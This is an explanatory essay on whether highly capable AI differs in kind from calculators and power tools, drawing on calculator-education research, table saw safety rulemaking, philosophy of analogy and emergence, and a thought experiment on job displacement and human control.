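# Does AI that outperforms people at most tasks differ in kind from calculators and power tools?

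## The comparison with calculators and power tools

Many people answer warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) by saying that AI is a tool. A calculator does sums faster than any accountant, and a power drill bores holes faster than any carpenter with a hand drill, yet people still work as accountants and carpenters. On this view, society will get used to AI as it got used to those machines, and today's alarm will come to look like the old fear of pocket calculators in schools.

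Much of the comparison is accurate. Companies build AI systems, people buy them, and a person usually decides what to use them for. A tool here means an artefact that a person uses to carry out a task they have chosen and direct. But a machine that outperforms people at most kinds of work may also complete long stretches of it with nobody directing each step. It is unclear whether such a machine still fits that definition, and whether the comparison is still reassuring.

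### From language models to agents

The current argument mostly concerns large language models, the software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A language model is a very large set of numbers that engineers adjust, using vast amounts of text, until the program can predict how a passage continues. The programmer Simon Willison explained on the podcast Theory of Change that the program works out the most likely next word, then repeats the step hundreds of times. He said Google's Bard chatbot learned from about 1.5 trillion words.

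This first stage yields a program that can produce fluent sentences of any sort. Developers then train it further to give useful answers. A newer kind of training arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1 models, and nearly every other major lab adopted it (Willison, 2025). Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as exercises in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever led to the right answer. Models trained this way work through intermediate steps before they answer, which the industry calls "reasoning".

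A language model on its own only returns text, so it needs other software to act. Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, described an early case, the chatbot with a search engine attached. When the model's output indicates that a search would help, the surrounding program runs the search and copies the results into the model's input, out of the user's sight, and the model continues from there. An AI agent is a model run in a similar loop, in which it chooses actions, carries them out through software such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and reacts to the results. The loop may repeat a hundred times. A person sets the goal and may not look at anything else until the work is finished.

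Programming illustrates this as of December 2026. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, dates the turning point, especially for coding, to November 2025, when the informal title of best model changed hands five times between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By the autumn of 2026, a programmer could have a model explain unfamiliar code, propose a change and revise it after a test, a routine that Huahai (2026) describes in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*. Developers also connect models to "coding harnesses", programs that let the models write software. Brett Codes (2026), in *AI is not “just a tool”*, complained in September that people were defending machine-written code even in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. OpenAI expects AI systems doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

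The phrase "outperforms humans at most tasks" echoes OpenAI's statement of principles, its Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the Charter to 2018. The definition covers only paid work, and "most" could mean 55 per cent of that work or 95.

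Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets a stricter standard. Two opposed groups of forecasters wrote it together. One expects AI to transform the world within a decade, while the other, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects it to spread gradually, as electricity did. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them, faster and more cheaply. It would learn, adapt to new situations and coordinate at least as well as top human workers. Both groups agree that AI is a normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be one.

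Their agreement is least helpful for AI that outperforms people at most tasks but not at nearly all. Such a system could satisfy OpenAI's definition and still fall well short of strong AGI, because people would remain better at a large minority of jobs and could move into them. The group that expects rapid change adds in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

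### Who makes the comparison

In his April 2023 essay, Willison gave practical advice and drew no lesson about society. People were using ChatGPT as a search engine and believing things it made up, so he suggested they treat it as a calculator for words, pasting in a text and asking for a summary, a rewrite or a list of the facts in it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told students in Tokyo in June 2023 that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words" and that teaching and examining would have to change, according to NDTV's *Homework Will “Never Be The Same” Says ChatGPT Founder* (2023). He used the phrase again at Harvard a year later. Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) reports him saying that schools had wanted to ban calculators too, because they thought mathematical education would be over once nobody worked out a sine by hand. By February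 2026 he was drawing the same parallel with search engines, according to Business Today (2026).

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) groups AI with earlier technologies that made people more capable, and in the same sentence predicts that people will do far more with it than they could with steam engines or electricity.

The longest list of precedents comes from Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division. Hardcore Software's *From Typewriters to Transformers* places AI after the typewriter, the calculator, the word processor and the nail gun. He argues that each tool takes over a layer of work so that people can attend to the layer above. He recalls that in 1983, his first year at university, the faculty worried that students who drafted on word processors would never learn to write, so they set up a trial in which most students drafted by hand and a few used word processors.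 The trial no longer mattered once Apple launched the Macintosh in January 1984 and filled the campuses with it.

Sinofsky admits that some of the fears came true, since by college he could barely write cursive, but he thinks the trade was a good one. He is less convincing on the objection that some tools do more harm than others and might justify a slower pace. He replies that change will come without consensus. That may be true, and it is a reason to expect AI to arrive, but it doesn't show that AI will be harmless.

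In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, used the comparison to argue against the fear that AI will cause human extinction. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". Fortune (2023) reported that he grants AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented but still regards it as a technical development that responds to prompts. Elsewhere in his essay, he calls AI "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, accused Andreessen of changing his account of what AI is every couple of pages.

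People still make this argument. *Nobody Forgot Math With Calculators* (way0utwest, 2026), posted in November, quotes an email offering an interview with someone who thinks the AI panic is overblown, and takes its title from the email's subject line. In September, timklapdor (2026) proposed in *AI is just a Text Processor* a humbler name for language models that would make talk of doom look absurd. He reasons that prompts, stories and program code are all text, so a machine that turns one into another is processing text. That description is accurate, but it leaves out that some text consists of commands, and when an agent's software executes them, it can delete files or send payments.

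### Five objections to the calculator

Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, wrote the most direct reply. She is a linguist at the University of Western Australia, and had heard a speaker on a panel ask what the big deal was, since generative AI was like a calculator. She names five differences:

- A calculator returns 111 for 888 ÷ 8 and nothing else. Language models invent facts, and they can persuade.
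- Making calculators raised no fundamental ethical dilemmas. For ChatGPT, workers in Kenya sifted traumatising material for a dollar or two an hour, and AI data centres compete with people for water in some of the driest places.
- Calculators never offered to decide what a person should eat or where to travel. She fears that reliance on AI wears away independent judgement.
- Calculators have no social or linguistic bias, whereas ChatGPT often rewords or mislabels varieties of English outside the mainstream.
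- Calculators keep to arithmetic. A chatbot can edit a novel, write an app and draw up a psychological profile of an acquaintance in one sitting.

The objections about labour, water and bias are serious, but they do little to distinguish AI from tools in general. Frank Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, observes that making even a hammer requires people to fell trees and mine ore, and laws on how those workers are treated. Brett Codes accepts the power drill as almost "just a tool". Much of his case against AI is that the companies rent the product out, retire models that customers rely on and will raise prices, but a drill company could do all of that too.

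Her first and last points are more fundamental, and Willison had conceded versions of both. The technologist Andy Baio pointed out to him that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, while a language model gives a slightly different reply each time. Later Anthony Bucci added that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses, while a chatbot's uses are open-ended. A person can learn once what a calculator is good for and then trust it, but has to keep learning what a chatbot is good for.

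In Boston University's *Stop Comparing ChatGPT to Calculators!*, an engineer argues that calculators and ChatGPT leave people different parts of the work. He was the first in his class to own an HP-35, an early scientific calculator, which computed sines and cosines while he worked on the engineering problem. ChatGPT takes the problem itself and returns a solution for the person to edit. He expects that it will eventually do the editing too.

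### Four conclusions from one comparison

People who call AI a tool usually do so to argue that society will adapt, that the user stays in control, that the user is responsible for any harm, or that existing rules are enough. They switch between these four claims, though each needs its own evidence and one can be true while another is false.

Altman and Sinofsky conclude that schools will adapt, and Andreessen concludes the same about the job market. He uses the standard economic argument that machines lower the cost of goods, buyers spend the savings on other things, and the new demand creates new work. Even if AI replaced all existing labour, he writes, the cycle would begin again. But new work helps displaced workers only if employers still prefer people for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in the US Senate in May 2023, said that the past was no guarantee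 and that he expected this technology to be different, though nobody could say over what period. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing also records that Altman was optimistic because GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, was good at "tasks, not jobs". That reason applied to one product in 2023 and would not apply to strong AGI, which is by definition good at jobs.

Adapting to a tool can also weaken a skill. The November post describes how its writer, who took years of calculus, now struggles each autumn to divide 16 by 7 when scoring volleyball players and has switched to an app. This is one person's experience, not a measurement, but it does not fit well with the email's account of adaptation.

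A separate claim is that the user stays in control. Altman urged the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", over which people have a great deal of control. Huahai defends the same idea against Rich Hickey, the inventor of the programming language Clojure, who holds that language models are automation and that nobody can wield them. Huahai replies that compilers and spreadsheets also work automatically, and that people wield them by choosing the inputs, examining the results and deciding what to do next. This reply is convincing when a programmer reads and tests each answer, but much less so when an agent takes hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the results.

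Control over AI does not guarantee that people will adapt to it. A company's directors might fully control their AI systems and use them to dismiss staff who never find comparable work. People could also adapt without keeping control, growing comfortable and prosperous among machines whose decisions no one understands any more.

Responsibility came up at the same hearing. Altman warned the senators against treating AI like social media, since it is "a tool that a user is using" to produce content (Tech Brew, 2023). He said users mostly understand that they must check what a model tells them, but he worried that they would check less as models improved. A month later in Tokyo, he said that OpenAI would feel "super responsible, no matter how it goes wrong". Makers of ordinary tools can be responsible too. Although a carpenter decides where every hole goes, the drill's manufacturer may be at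 fault if bad wiring electrocutes an assistant. Likewise, a shopkeeper who lets an AI agent handle refunds may owe a customer money without knowing how the agent reached its decision.

People who call AI a tool disagree widely about how to regulate it. Andreessen argues that new laws are unnecessary because hacking, theft and building a bioweapon are already crimes. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators that AI is "just a tool", and concluded that Congress should regulate particular uses, most strictly where the risk is greatest, rather than the technology itself. Altman, who also called GPT-4 a tool, suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability.

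Elavsky's example of the car explains how they can disagree so widely. He accepts that AI is a tool and that it matters how people use it. But drivers control their cars too, and seatbelts still save lives however well people drive. Nor did careful driving restore the pavements that American cities lost to cars. Andreessen's list of crimes includes only deliberate misuse, so it does not cover a firm that replaces its clerks with software.

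## What calculators and power tools changed

The word "computer" originally meant a person who did calculations. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed computers to work through long calculations by hand, each doing one part and passing the result on. Dorothy Vaughan, Lessie Hunter and Vivian Adair did this work at NASA.

Better mechanical desk calculators made NASA's human computers faster but did not end their occupation. The electronic digital computer ended it during the 1950s and 1960s because it could run a whole sequence of operations from a program, without anyone keying in each calculation and copying out the answer. Dorothy Vaughan, one of the human computers, learned FORTRAN and stayed on as a programmer. Her career shows that a human computer could make this change, but not how many did.

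Cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, classes an adult's use of a calculator as a neutral replacement of mental work, since the adult already knows arithmetic and still picks the numbers and the operation. She classes the digital computer's replacement of people who calculated by hand as harmful displacement, with a loss of skill. "Harmful" is open to dispute, because programming grew into a much larger occupation than hand computation had ever been, and economists disagree about how reliably new work replaces old. Still, the calculator is the more comforting precedent because it took over one step of a job, whereas the digital computer also took over the steps between calculations, and the job disappeared.

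### Calculators in the classroom

Most people who cite the calculator have schools in mind. In the mid-1970s, when calculators were becoming cheap enough for classrooms, 72 per cent of respondents to a magazine survey, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving them to seventh graders, who are about twelve. Scientific American's *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* describes a professor who asked what pupils would do when the battery ran out. By 1987, an estimated 20 to 50 per cent of American elementary classes used calculators to some extent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*.

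Researchers tested the fear that calculators would harm pupils' learning of mathematics. In a typical experiment, two groups of pupils studied the same mathematics, one with calculators and one without, and then took the same test. Marilyn Suydam of Ohio State University collected 75 studies from the late 1960s and the 1970s, mostly in elementary schools. Barton's *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students* reports that 47 of Suydam's comparisons showed no significant difference, 43 favoured the calculator group and five favoured the group without calculators.

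Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, measured the difference. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published the first in 1986, covering 79 studies, and Aimee Ellington published the second in 2003, covering 54. They reported effect sizes, calculated by dividing the gap between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The *EEF Maths Evidence Review*, written for an English education charity, reports the results.

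| What researchers measured | Hembree and Dessart, 1986 | Ellington, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculator in the test | 0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Calculation, calculator allowed in the test | 0.64 (29 studies) | 0.32 (19 studies) |
| Problem solving | 0.20 (33 studies) | 0.22 (12 studies) |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 (56 studies) | 0.20 (12 studies) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 moves an average pupil to about the 55th percentile. An effect of 0.64 moves the same pupil to about the 74th, but the larger figure comes from tests taken with a calculator. Loveless (2004), in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, warns that such tests may partly measure skill with the calculator. On tests without calculators, the average pupil who had learned with one did about as well as other pupils, so the fear that arithmetic would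 collapse was wrong.

Fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, was an exception. Across seven studies, Hembree and Dessart found that fourth graders taught with calculators did worse at calculation without them, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. Barton adds that the loss was among pupils of average ability, who did better at problem solving, but that weaker and stronger pupils showed no clear effect. Ellington could not settle whether calculators harm children this young because, as Loveless points out, fewer than a fifth of her studies included children in fourth grade or below, the years in which schools teach basic arithmetic. Ellington advised restricting calculators at that age to experimenting and developing concepts. Most of her studies also tested pupils immediately after the lessons, so they provide little evidence of what pupils remembered years later.

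How teachers used calculators seems to have mattered more than whether they allowed them. An English project of the late 1980s and early 1990s, Calculator-Aware Number, gave primary pupils calculators but also taught them to break numbers down and work in their heads. In a follow-up, Kenneth Ruthven found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, calculated more fluently and used calculators less than a comparison group. A separate long-term study in England found lower attainment among pupils who used calculators on most days and among those who hardly ever used them, though this correlation cannot show which caused which.

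Loveless also looked at national results on arithmetic questions that American pupils answered without calculators between 1982 and 1999. Scores generally rose in the 1980s. Most fell in the 1990s, and the steepest drop was in fractions at age seventeen, from 75.8 per cent correct to 55.5. Black students lost more than 33 points on those questions and white students nearly 18. But teenagers improved on questions about percentages throughout the decade.

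Calculators may not be to blame for students' weaker skills with fractions. In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended both using calculators from kindergarten and spending less time on pencil-and-paper computation, and most states modelled their standards on its advice. Students who spent less time on fractions would probably be worse at them with or without a calculator, and national averages can't separate the two causes. But part of what people now call adapting to the calculator was a decision to care less about certain skills.

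### The abacus and the calculator

David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sorts thinking aids by what a person can do once the aid is gone. People who practise long enough on an abacus can often calculate without one by picturing the beads. Someone who relies on a calculator gets the right answer but is no better at arithmetic without it, and may be worse. Krakauer calls the abacus a complementary artefact and the calculator a competitive one. He draws the same contrast between a map, which can teach people their way around a city, and satellite navigation, which can spare them from learning it.

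The classroom experiments come close to testing this idea, since many of them took the calculator away before the exam. On average the pupils had lost nothing, and in Ruthven's schools they had gained. That counts against treating competition as a fixed property of the calculator. The evidence better fits Guest's view that the same device harms a child who has not yet learned to add but not an adult who has. But she may be too confident that adults lose none of their existing skills. The volleyball scorer who now needs an app for division once knew how to do it, and experiments on schoolchildren would not detect a loss that took decades.

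In *The calculator analogy*, published in December 2025, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ask how much of this history carries over to language models. They draw five lessons from the calculator research:

- Calculators generally maintained or slightly improved learning.
- The gains were largest when teachers built lessons around the device.
- Results depended on whether pupils could also use it in the test.
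- Pupils who used calculators enjoyed mathematics more and felt more confident.
- Good teaching did more than access to the machines to determine who benefited.

They slightly overstate the first lesson, since they report no evidence of general skill erosion "across grades or ability levels" and leave out the fourth-grade result. The other lessons hold up well, and the early evidence on language models looks similar. Voinea and colleagues cite four recent meta-analyses that found moderate to large gains in achievement when students used language models, though most of the experiments lasted only weeks and had no follow-up test. In one study, students who revised a draft written by AI showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote alone. This suggests that, as with calculators, the effect depends a lot on how people use the output.

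One argument for a difference rests on dividing work into three stages: deciding what to put in, transforming it, and interpreting what comes out. A calculator automates only the middle stage. When friends split a restaurant bill, it adds and divides, but somebody still has to decide which items belong in the total and why division is the right operation, and then make sense of the answer. A student can hand all three stages to a language model by asking it to propose the question, develop the argument and explain the result.

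Voinea and colleagues name two further differences. A language model returns polished prose that looks finished, whereas a calculator returns a number that the user still has to interpret. Language models also sometimes invent facts, an objection Rodriguez Louro also raised, so the user has more to check. Better models may make fewer of these errors, but they would make it more tempting to hand over all three stages. As a remedy, Voinea and colleagues suggest that schools teach patience, scepticism and intellectual humility, and that developers build "study modes" that offer hints instead of complete answers. They have not tested whether these ideas work.

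The third stage matters outside schools too. A writing teacher describes colleagues' stories of students who let a spreadsheet do a calculation and don't notice that the answer is a thousand times too big, or negative when it should be positive. Inframethodology's *Calculators, Screwdrivers, and Other Tools* recommends having students first estimate the answer without a machine, so they know roughly what to expect.

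### Power tools and the table saw

Power tools changed what a carpenter has to be good at. With a handsaw, a straight cut depends on the carpenter's arm. On a table saw, a motor drives the blade and a metal guide called a fence keeps the board straight as the operator pushes it through, so one person can make many accurate cuts in the time one long cut takes by hand. The carpenter still has to choose the wood, plan the order of the cuts and set the fence. The writing teacher makes the same point about apprentices, who should be able to explain how they would approach a job, pick suitable boards and judge rough dimensions by eye before they touch a tool. These claims are judgements about a craft and aren't backed by measurements like those that exist for calculators.

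Injuries from power tools are much better documented. In the Federal Register (2023), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that Americans had about ten million table saws in use in 2021. Hospital emergency departments treated about 30,000 injuries from contact with the blade that year, about one for every 330 saws. About 3,400 of these injuries were amputations. In a closer study of injuries from 2017, 96 per cent involved a finger.

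Manufacturers had already tried to make the saws safer. Since January 2010, a voluntary standard has called for new table saws to come with an improved removable guard and a riving knife, a metal plate behind the blade that stops the two halves of a board from closing on it. Yet emergency departments treated about as many injuries in 2021 as in 2010, and the commission's staff found no significant trend in between, even after allowing for the number of saws in use. One reason is that people remove the guards to see the blade better or to make cuts the guards obstruct. The manufacturers' trade group examined 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015. About a third involved saws that came with the new guards, and more than half of those users had removed them.

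Some table saws have a safety device that doesn't depend on the user's caution. SawStop's inventors developed it in 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, and saws with the technology went on sale in 2004. When a finger touches the blade, the saw detects it electrically, a brake stops the blade, and the blade drops below the table. The user usually gets a small cut instead of what might have been an amputation.

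In April 2003, people associated with SawStop asked the commission to require such protection on all table saws. The commission took until October 2011 to begin formal rulemaking and until May 2017 to propose a rule. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe, standing in for a finger, that moved towards the blade at one metre per second. UL, which writes safety standards, held votes in 2015 and 2016 on adding similar requirements to its voluntary standards, and both proposals failed.

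Patents complicated the dispute. Bosch had developed a rival system, but SawStop accused it of patent infringement, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing and selling those saws. A safety requirement could have given SawStop a great deal of power over its competitors. Price also mattered, since the cheapest bench saws sold for $129. The Consumer Product Safety Commission voted three to one for a revised proposal, which it published in November 2023. By then, two of SawStop's patents had expired. The commission estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments, and that its benefits would exceed its costs by between $1.28 billion and $2.32 billion a year.

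The commission then changed leadership and dropped the plan. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), issued that August, put the table saw rule first on a list of proposals to abandon. It objected to rules that add unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage, but did not explain which objection applied to table saws. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reports that consumer advocates predicted more amputations. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September, and this appears to be the latest federal action. If the commission decides to regulate the hazard, it must publish a new proposal.

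Adapting to table saws has largely meant living with a steady number of injuries. In *Power Saw Safety Requires Constant Vigilance* (December 2026), the US homebuilders' association, NAHB, was still warning its members against complacency. People may reasonably think that cheap, useful saws are worth the risk, and cautious buyers can pay more for the device. But more than 22 years after the petition, the United States still had no rule requiring the device, even though the injuries had been counted and the device was on sale. This history gives little support to the idea that society reliably fixes a tool's dangers once it understands them.

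### What the earlier tools had in common

Calculators and power tools caused losses as well as gains, but four shared properties kept those losses manageable.

A table saw makes straight cuts in wood and similar materials, and a calculator handles numbers and formal mathematics. Neither could take over the rest of a carpenter's or an engineer's job. The digital computer that put human computers out of work had a much wider range of uses, which is one reason to be careful about citing it as a reassuring precedent.

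An operator also set each task, by keying in a sum or feeding in a board, so someone present always knew what the machine was supposed to be doing.

Calculators and power tools are predictable. The same keys on a calculator give the same answer, and a table saw cuts where the operator has set the fence. The saw can still throw a board back at its user, but engineers understand the mechanical causes well enough to have designed the riving knife, which reduces the risk.

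Finally, the harm mostly stayed where the tool was used. Thirty thousand saw injuries a year are separate accidents, nearly all to the operator's hand, and one accident does not make the next saw more dangerous. A faulty design can injure many buyers, as product liability law recognises, but each injury still happens at a single saw. A calculator's wrong answer can cause harm elsewhere, such as in a drug dose or the plans for a bridge, but only if someone copies it down and nobody checks it.

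## What makes a difference one of kind

People who cite the calculator against worries about AI seldom set out the whole argument. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. Calculators and power tools did narrow jobs predictably, under an operator's direction, and most of the harm they caused stayed where people used them.
2. Society adapted to them.
3. AI is a tool as well.
4. So society will adapt to AI.

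The conclusion could also be that users will stay in control, that users are responsible for any harm, or that existing rules are enough. Every version depends heavily on what "tool" means. If a tool is anything that companies make and people use, AI is a tool, but so is a machine gun, and the history of the calculator gives no reassurance about machine guns. If a tool must also be narrow, predictable and under an operator's direction, that history is more reassuring, but people disagree about whether AI is a tool in that sense.

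### When a resemblance counts as evidence

The numbered steps form an argument by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such arguments generally have this form: two things are alike in some known respects, and the first has a further feature, so the second plausibly has it too. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and often it doesn't follow at all. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Paul Bartha (2020) discusses the crudest version, "bare analogy", which treats any resemblance as support and so allows absurd arguments. For example, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", and swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

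Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter method in 1966. She put the familiar case in one column of a table and the new case in another. Similarities and differences run across the table, and causes run down each column. For AI the table might look like this:

| Calculators and power tools | AI that outperforms people at most tasks |
|---|---|
| Companies make them and people buy them | The same |
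| Each does a narrow kind of work | It does many kinds of work |
| An operator sets each task | An agent may take hundreds of steps on its own |
| The same input gives the same result | The same request can give different results |
| Most harm stays where people use them | An agent can delete files or send payments elsewhere |
| Society adapted | Unknown |

Hesse required that the features the two cases share be causally linked to the outcome in the familiar case, and that the new case not lack anything essential to the familiar one. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. A fluid is conserved, so whatever leaves one place turns up in another. Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved.

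She should have asked what the analogy was for before judging what was essential. Rectangles and boxes differ in something as basic as their number of dimensions, yet one is a good guide to the other. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which correctly suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Both results hold because two or three positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For a rectangle, the numbers are the lengths of two adjacent sides, and their product is the area. For a box with sides a, b and c, they are the face areas ab, bc and ca, and their product is the square of the volume. The extra dimension doesn't affect this argument, although it would invalidate many others.

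In Bartha's own theory, someone who offers an analogy must first explain what connected the known features to the outcome in the familiar case. A critic then checks whether the new case lacks anything the explanation relied on. If it does, the analogy fails, however many other similarities there are.

British judges reasoned this way about defective products. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in it. The maker could foresee that carelessness would hurt someone, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink beforehand. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair work brought down a lift. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane resembles a lift far more than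 a bottle of ginger beer does, but the workman lost because the reason for the original decision did not apply to him.

The calculator comparison works only if society adapted to earlier machines because of properties that AI shares. Companies make and sell both kinds of machine, but that explains little about why people adapted. Some causes do seem to carry over. Schools can rewrite their examinations again, and cheaper goods can again leave buyers with money to spend on something else. But workers whose task a machine took over also relied on the many other tasks that the machine could not do, and AI that outperforms people at most tasks would leave them far fewer of those.

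A defender of the comparison could reply that nobody needs to know the cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and noise. Pointed metal rods attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. Perhaps society has likewise adapted to every earlier tool and will adapt to AI, even if nobody knows why.

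The record is less consistent than that. The digital computer ended the occupation of human computer, and table saws still injure tens of thousands of Americans a year. Franklin also drew a more modest conclusion from his list: "Let the experiment be made." His list was a good reason to test lightning, but people usually cite the calculator as a reason to stop worrying about the result.

### Degree, threshold and kind

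The American philosopher Mortimer Adler examined what "different in kind" means in a 1967 book about human beings and other animals. In a later restatement, reprinted as *Intellect* (Adler, 2020), he explains that two runways, for example, differ in degree when one is longer than the other. Vertebrates differ in kind from invertebrates because only vertebrates have backbones.

Some differences in kind are explained by an underlying difference of degree. People can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe in steam, yet all three consist of the same molecules moving more or less vigorously. Adler called such a difference superficial. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a RAND Corporation paper that discusses Adler's book, defines the term more formally. A difference is superficial when some quantity, such as molecular activity, is above a critical threshold in one thing and below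 it in the other, and this fully explains why one has a property that the other lacks. If no such threshold explains the difference, it is radical.

Adler also warned that a wide gap in degree can look like a difference in kind when nobody has seen anything in between. Comparing a pocket calculator with a modern AI agent may give that impression because it skips decades of intermediate machines.

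Adler hesitated to give even one example of a radical difference outside humanity, because he expected somebody to discover an underlying difference of degree. Economos objected that his definition made radical differences too common. Every physical object occupies its own place, so any two objects would differ radically, even identical calculators on the same desk. She thought that limiting which properties count could probably fix this, but she still suspected that radical differences depend on how people choose to describe things. For example, a gas has a temperature and a single molecule does not, but only because the concept of temperature has no meaning for one molecule.

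Adler thought that testing a machine could settle how deeply human beings differ from the rest of nature. In an August 1967 lecture, published as *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, Adler (2007) considered Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Adler said that if the interrogator could do no better than guess, matter alone must be able to think, and human beings would differ from the rest of nature only superficially. He expected an answer within 50 to 150 years.

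Calculators and AI systems need no such test, since both consist entirely of circuits running programs. By Adler's standards, they probably differ superficially at most. But "superficial" describes what explains a difference, not how much it matters. The difference between ice and liquid water is superficial in this sense, yet it determines whether a person can walk across a lake. So people who say that AI is only arithmetic, or only text processing, may well be right that nothing radical separates it from earlier machines, but that doesn't show whether society will adapt to it.

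In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) explained why more of the same can behave in a new way. He accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out from them how large collections of particles behave. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own. For example, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, thirty years before anyone explained it.

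His simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, which form a pyramid. The nitrogen atom can slip between the hydrogens to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out, and this happens about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and in theory it must also flip, but nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about forty atoms, never flip, and every one that a living thing makes twists the same way. The same laws of physics apply throughout the series, and no molecule in it marks the point where a stable shape begins, yet sugar behaves completely differently from ammonia.

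Anderson's argument refutes the claim that a system can't do anything new because it only has more of what earlier systems had, but it doesn't support the claim that a large enough AI system must do something new. Anderson himself cautioned that there may be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex biological or cultural ones. He ended with a dialogue in which F. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway replies, "Yes, they have more money." Hemingway is right about the cause, but a large enough fortune also lets its owner stop working, which a slightly better salary does not.

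### From one task to all of them

Suppose all human work consists of ten thousand tasks, and a company sells a device that does one of them better than people, at no greater cost. Each new version can do one more of the tasks.

The first version is much like a calculator, which spares a bookkeeper from adding up columns but leaves the rest of the job to do. By the tenth version, the device has taken over ten tasks. If these are spread across ten occupations, each job changes slightly, but if they all belong to one occupation, that occupation may disappear, as hand computing did. Even then, the people who lose their jobs have 9,990 other tasks to turn to.

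If AI outperforms people at five thousand tasks, half of the total, displaced workers can still move to other work, but it is harder because they compete with far more people for it. Much of that work may need years of training, and a later version of the AI might learn to do it before they finish. Averages would hide how unevenly this affects people, since some would have most of their skills in the remaining half of tasks and others would have almost none.

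If machines do all ten thousand tasks better than people, displaced workers have no task to move to where people still do better. Some people might still have jobs, because customers like to deal with a person or because the law reserves certain posts for people. Those would be new reasons for optimism, and the old one, that machines always left plenty of work which people did better, would no longer hold.

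Control over the device changes differently across the same series. Anyone using the first version can choose the task and check the answer against a rough estimate. But choosing tasks, checking results and noticing problems are also work, so they are on the list of ten thousand tasks. Once the device does them better than people, its owner can still give it orders but is no longer the best judge of how well it carries them out. This could happen at version three thousand or version nine thousand, depending on the order in which the device learns its tasks.

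The number of tasks a device can do also doesn't measure how much it does without instructions. A single-task machine can do damage if it runs unattended, while a machine that could do everything might wait for a person's approval at every step. People may therefore lose control of machines well before or well after machines leave them without work.

### Why a missing line proves little

No single version in this series looks decisive, since a device that does 5,001 tasks better than people hardly differs from one that does 5,000. But the first and last devices may still differ in kind, even if no single step creates that difference.

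The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces this reasoning to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that even a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also works backwards. A million grains make a heap, and taking one away never seems to destroy it, so a single grain must be a heap.

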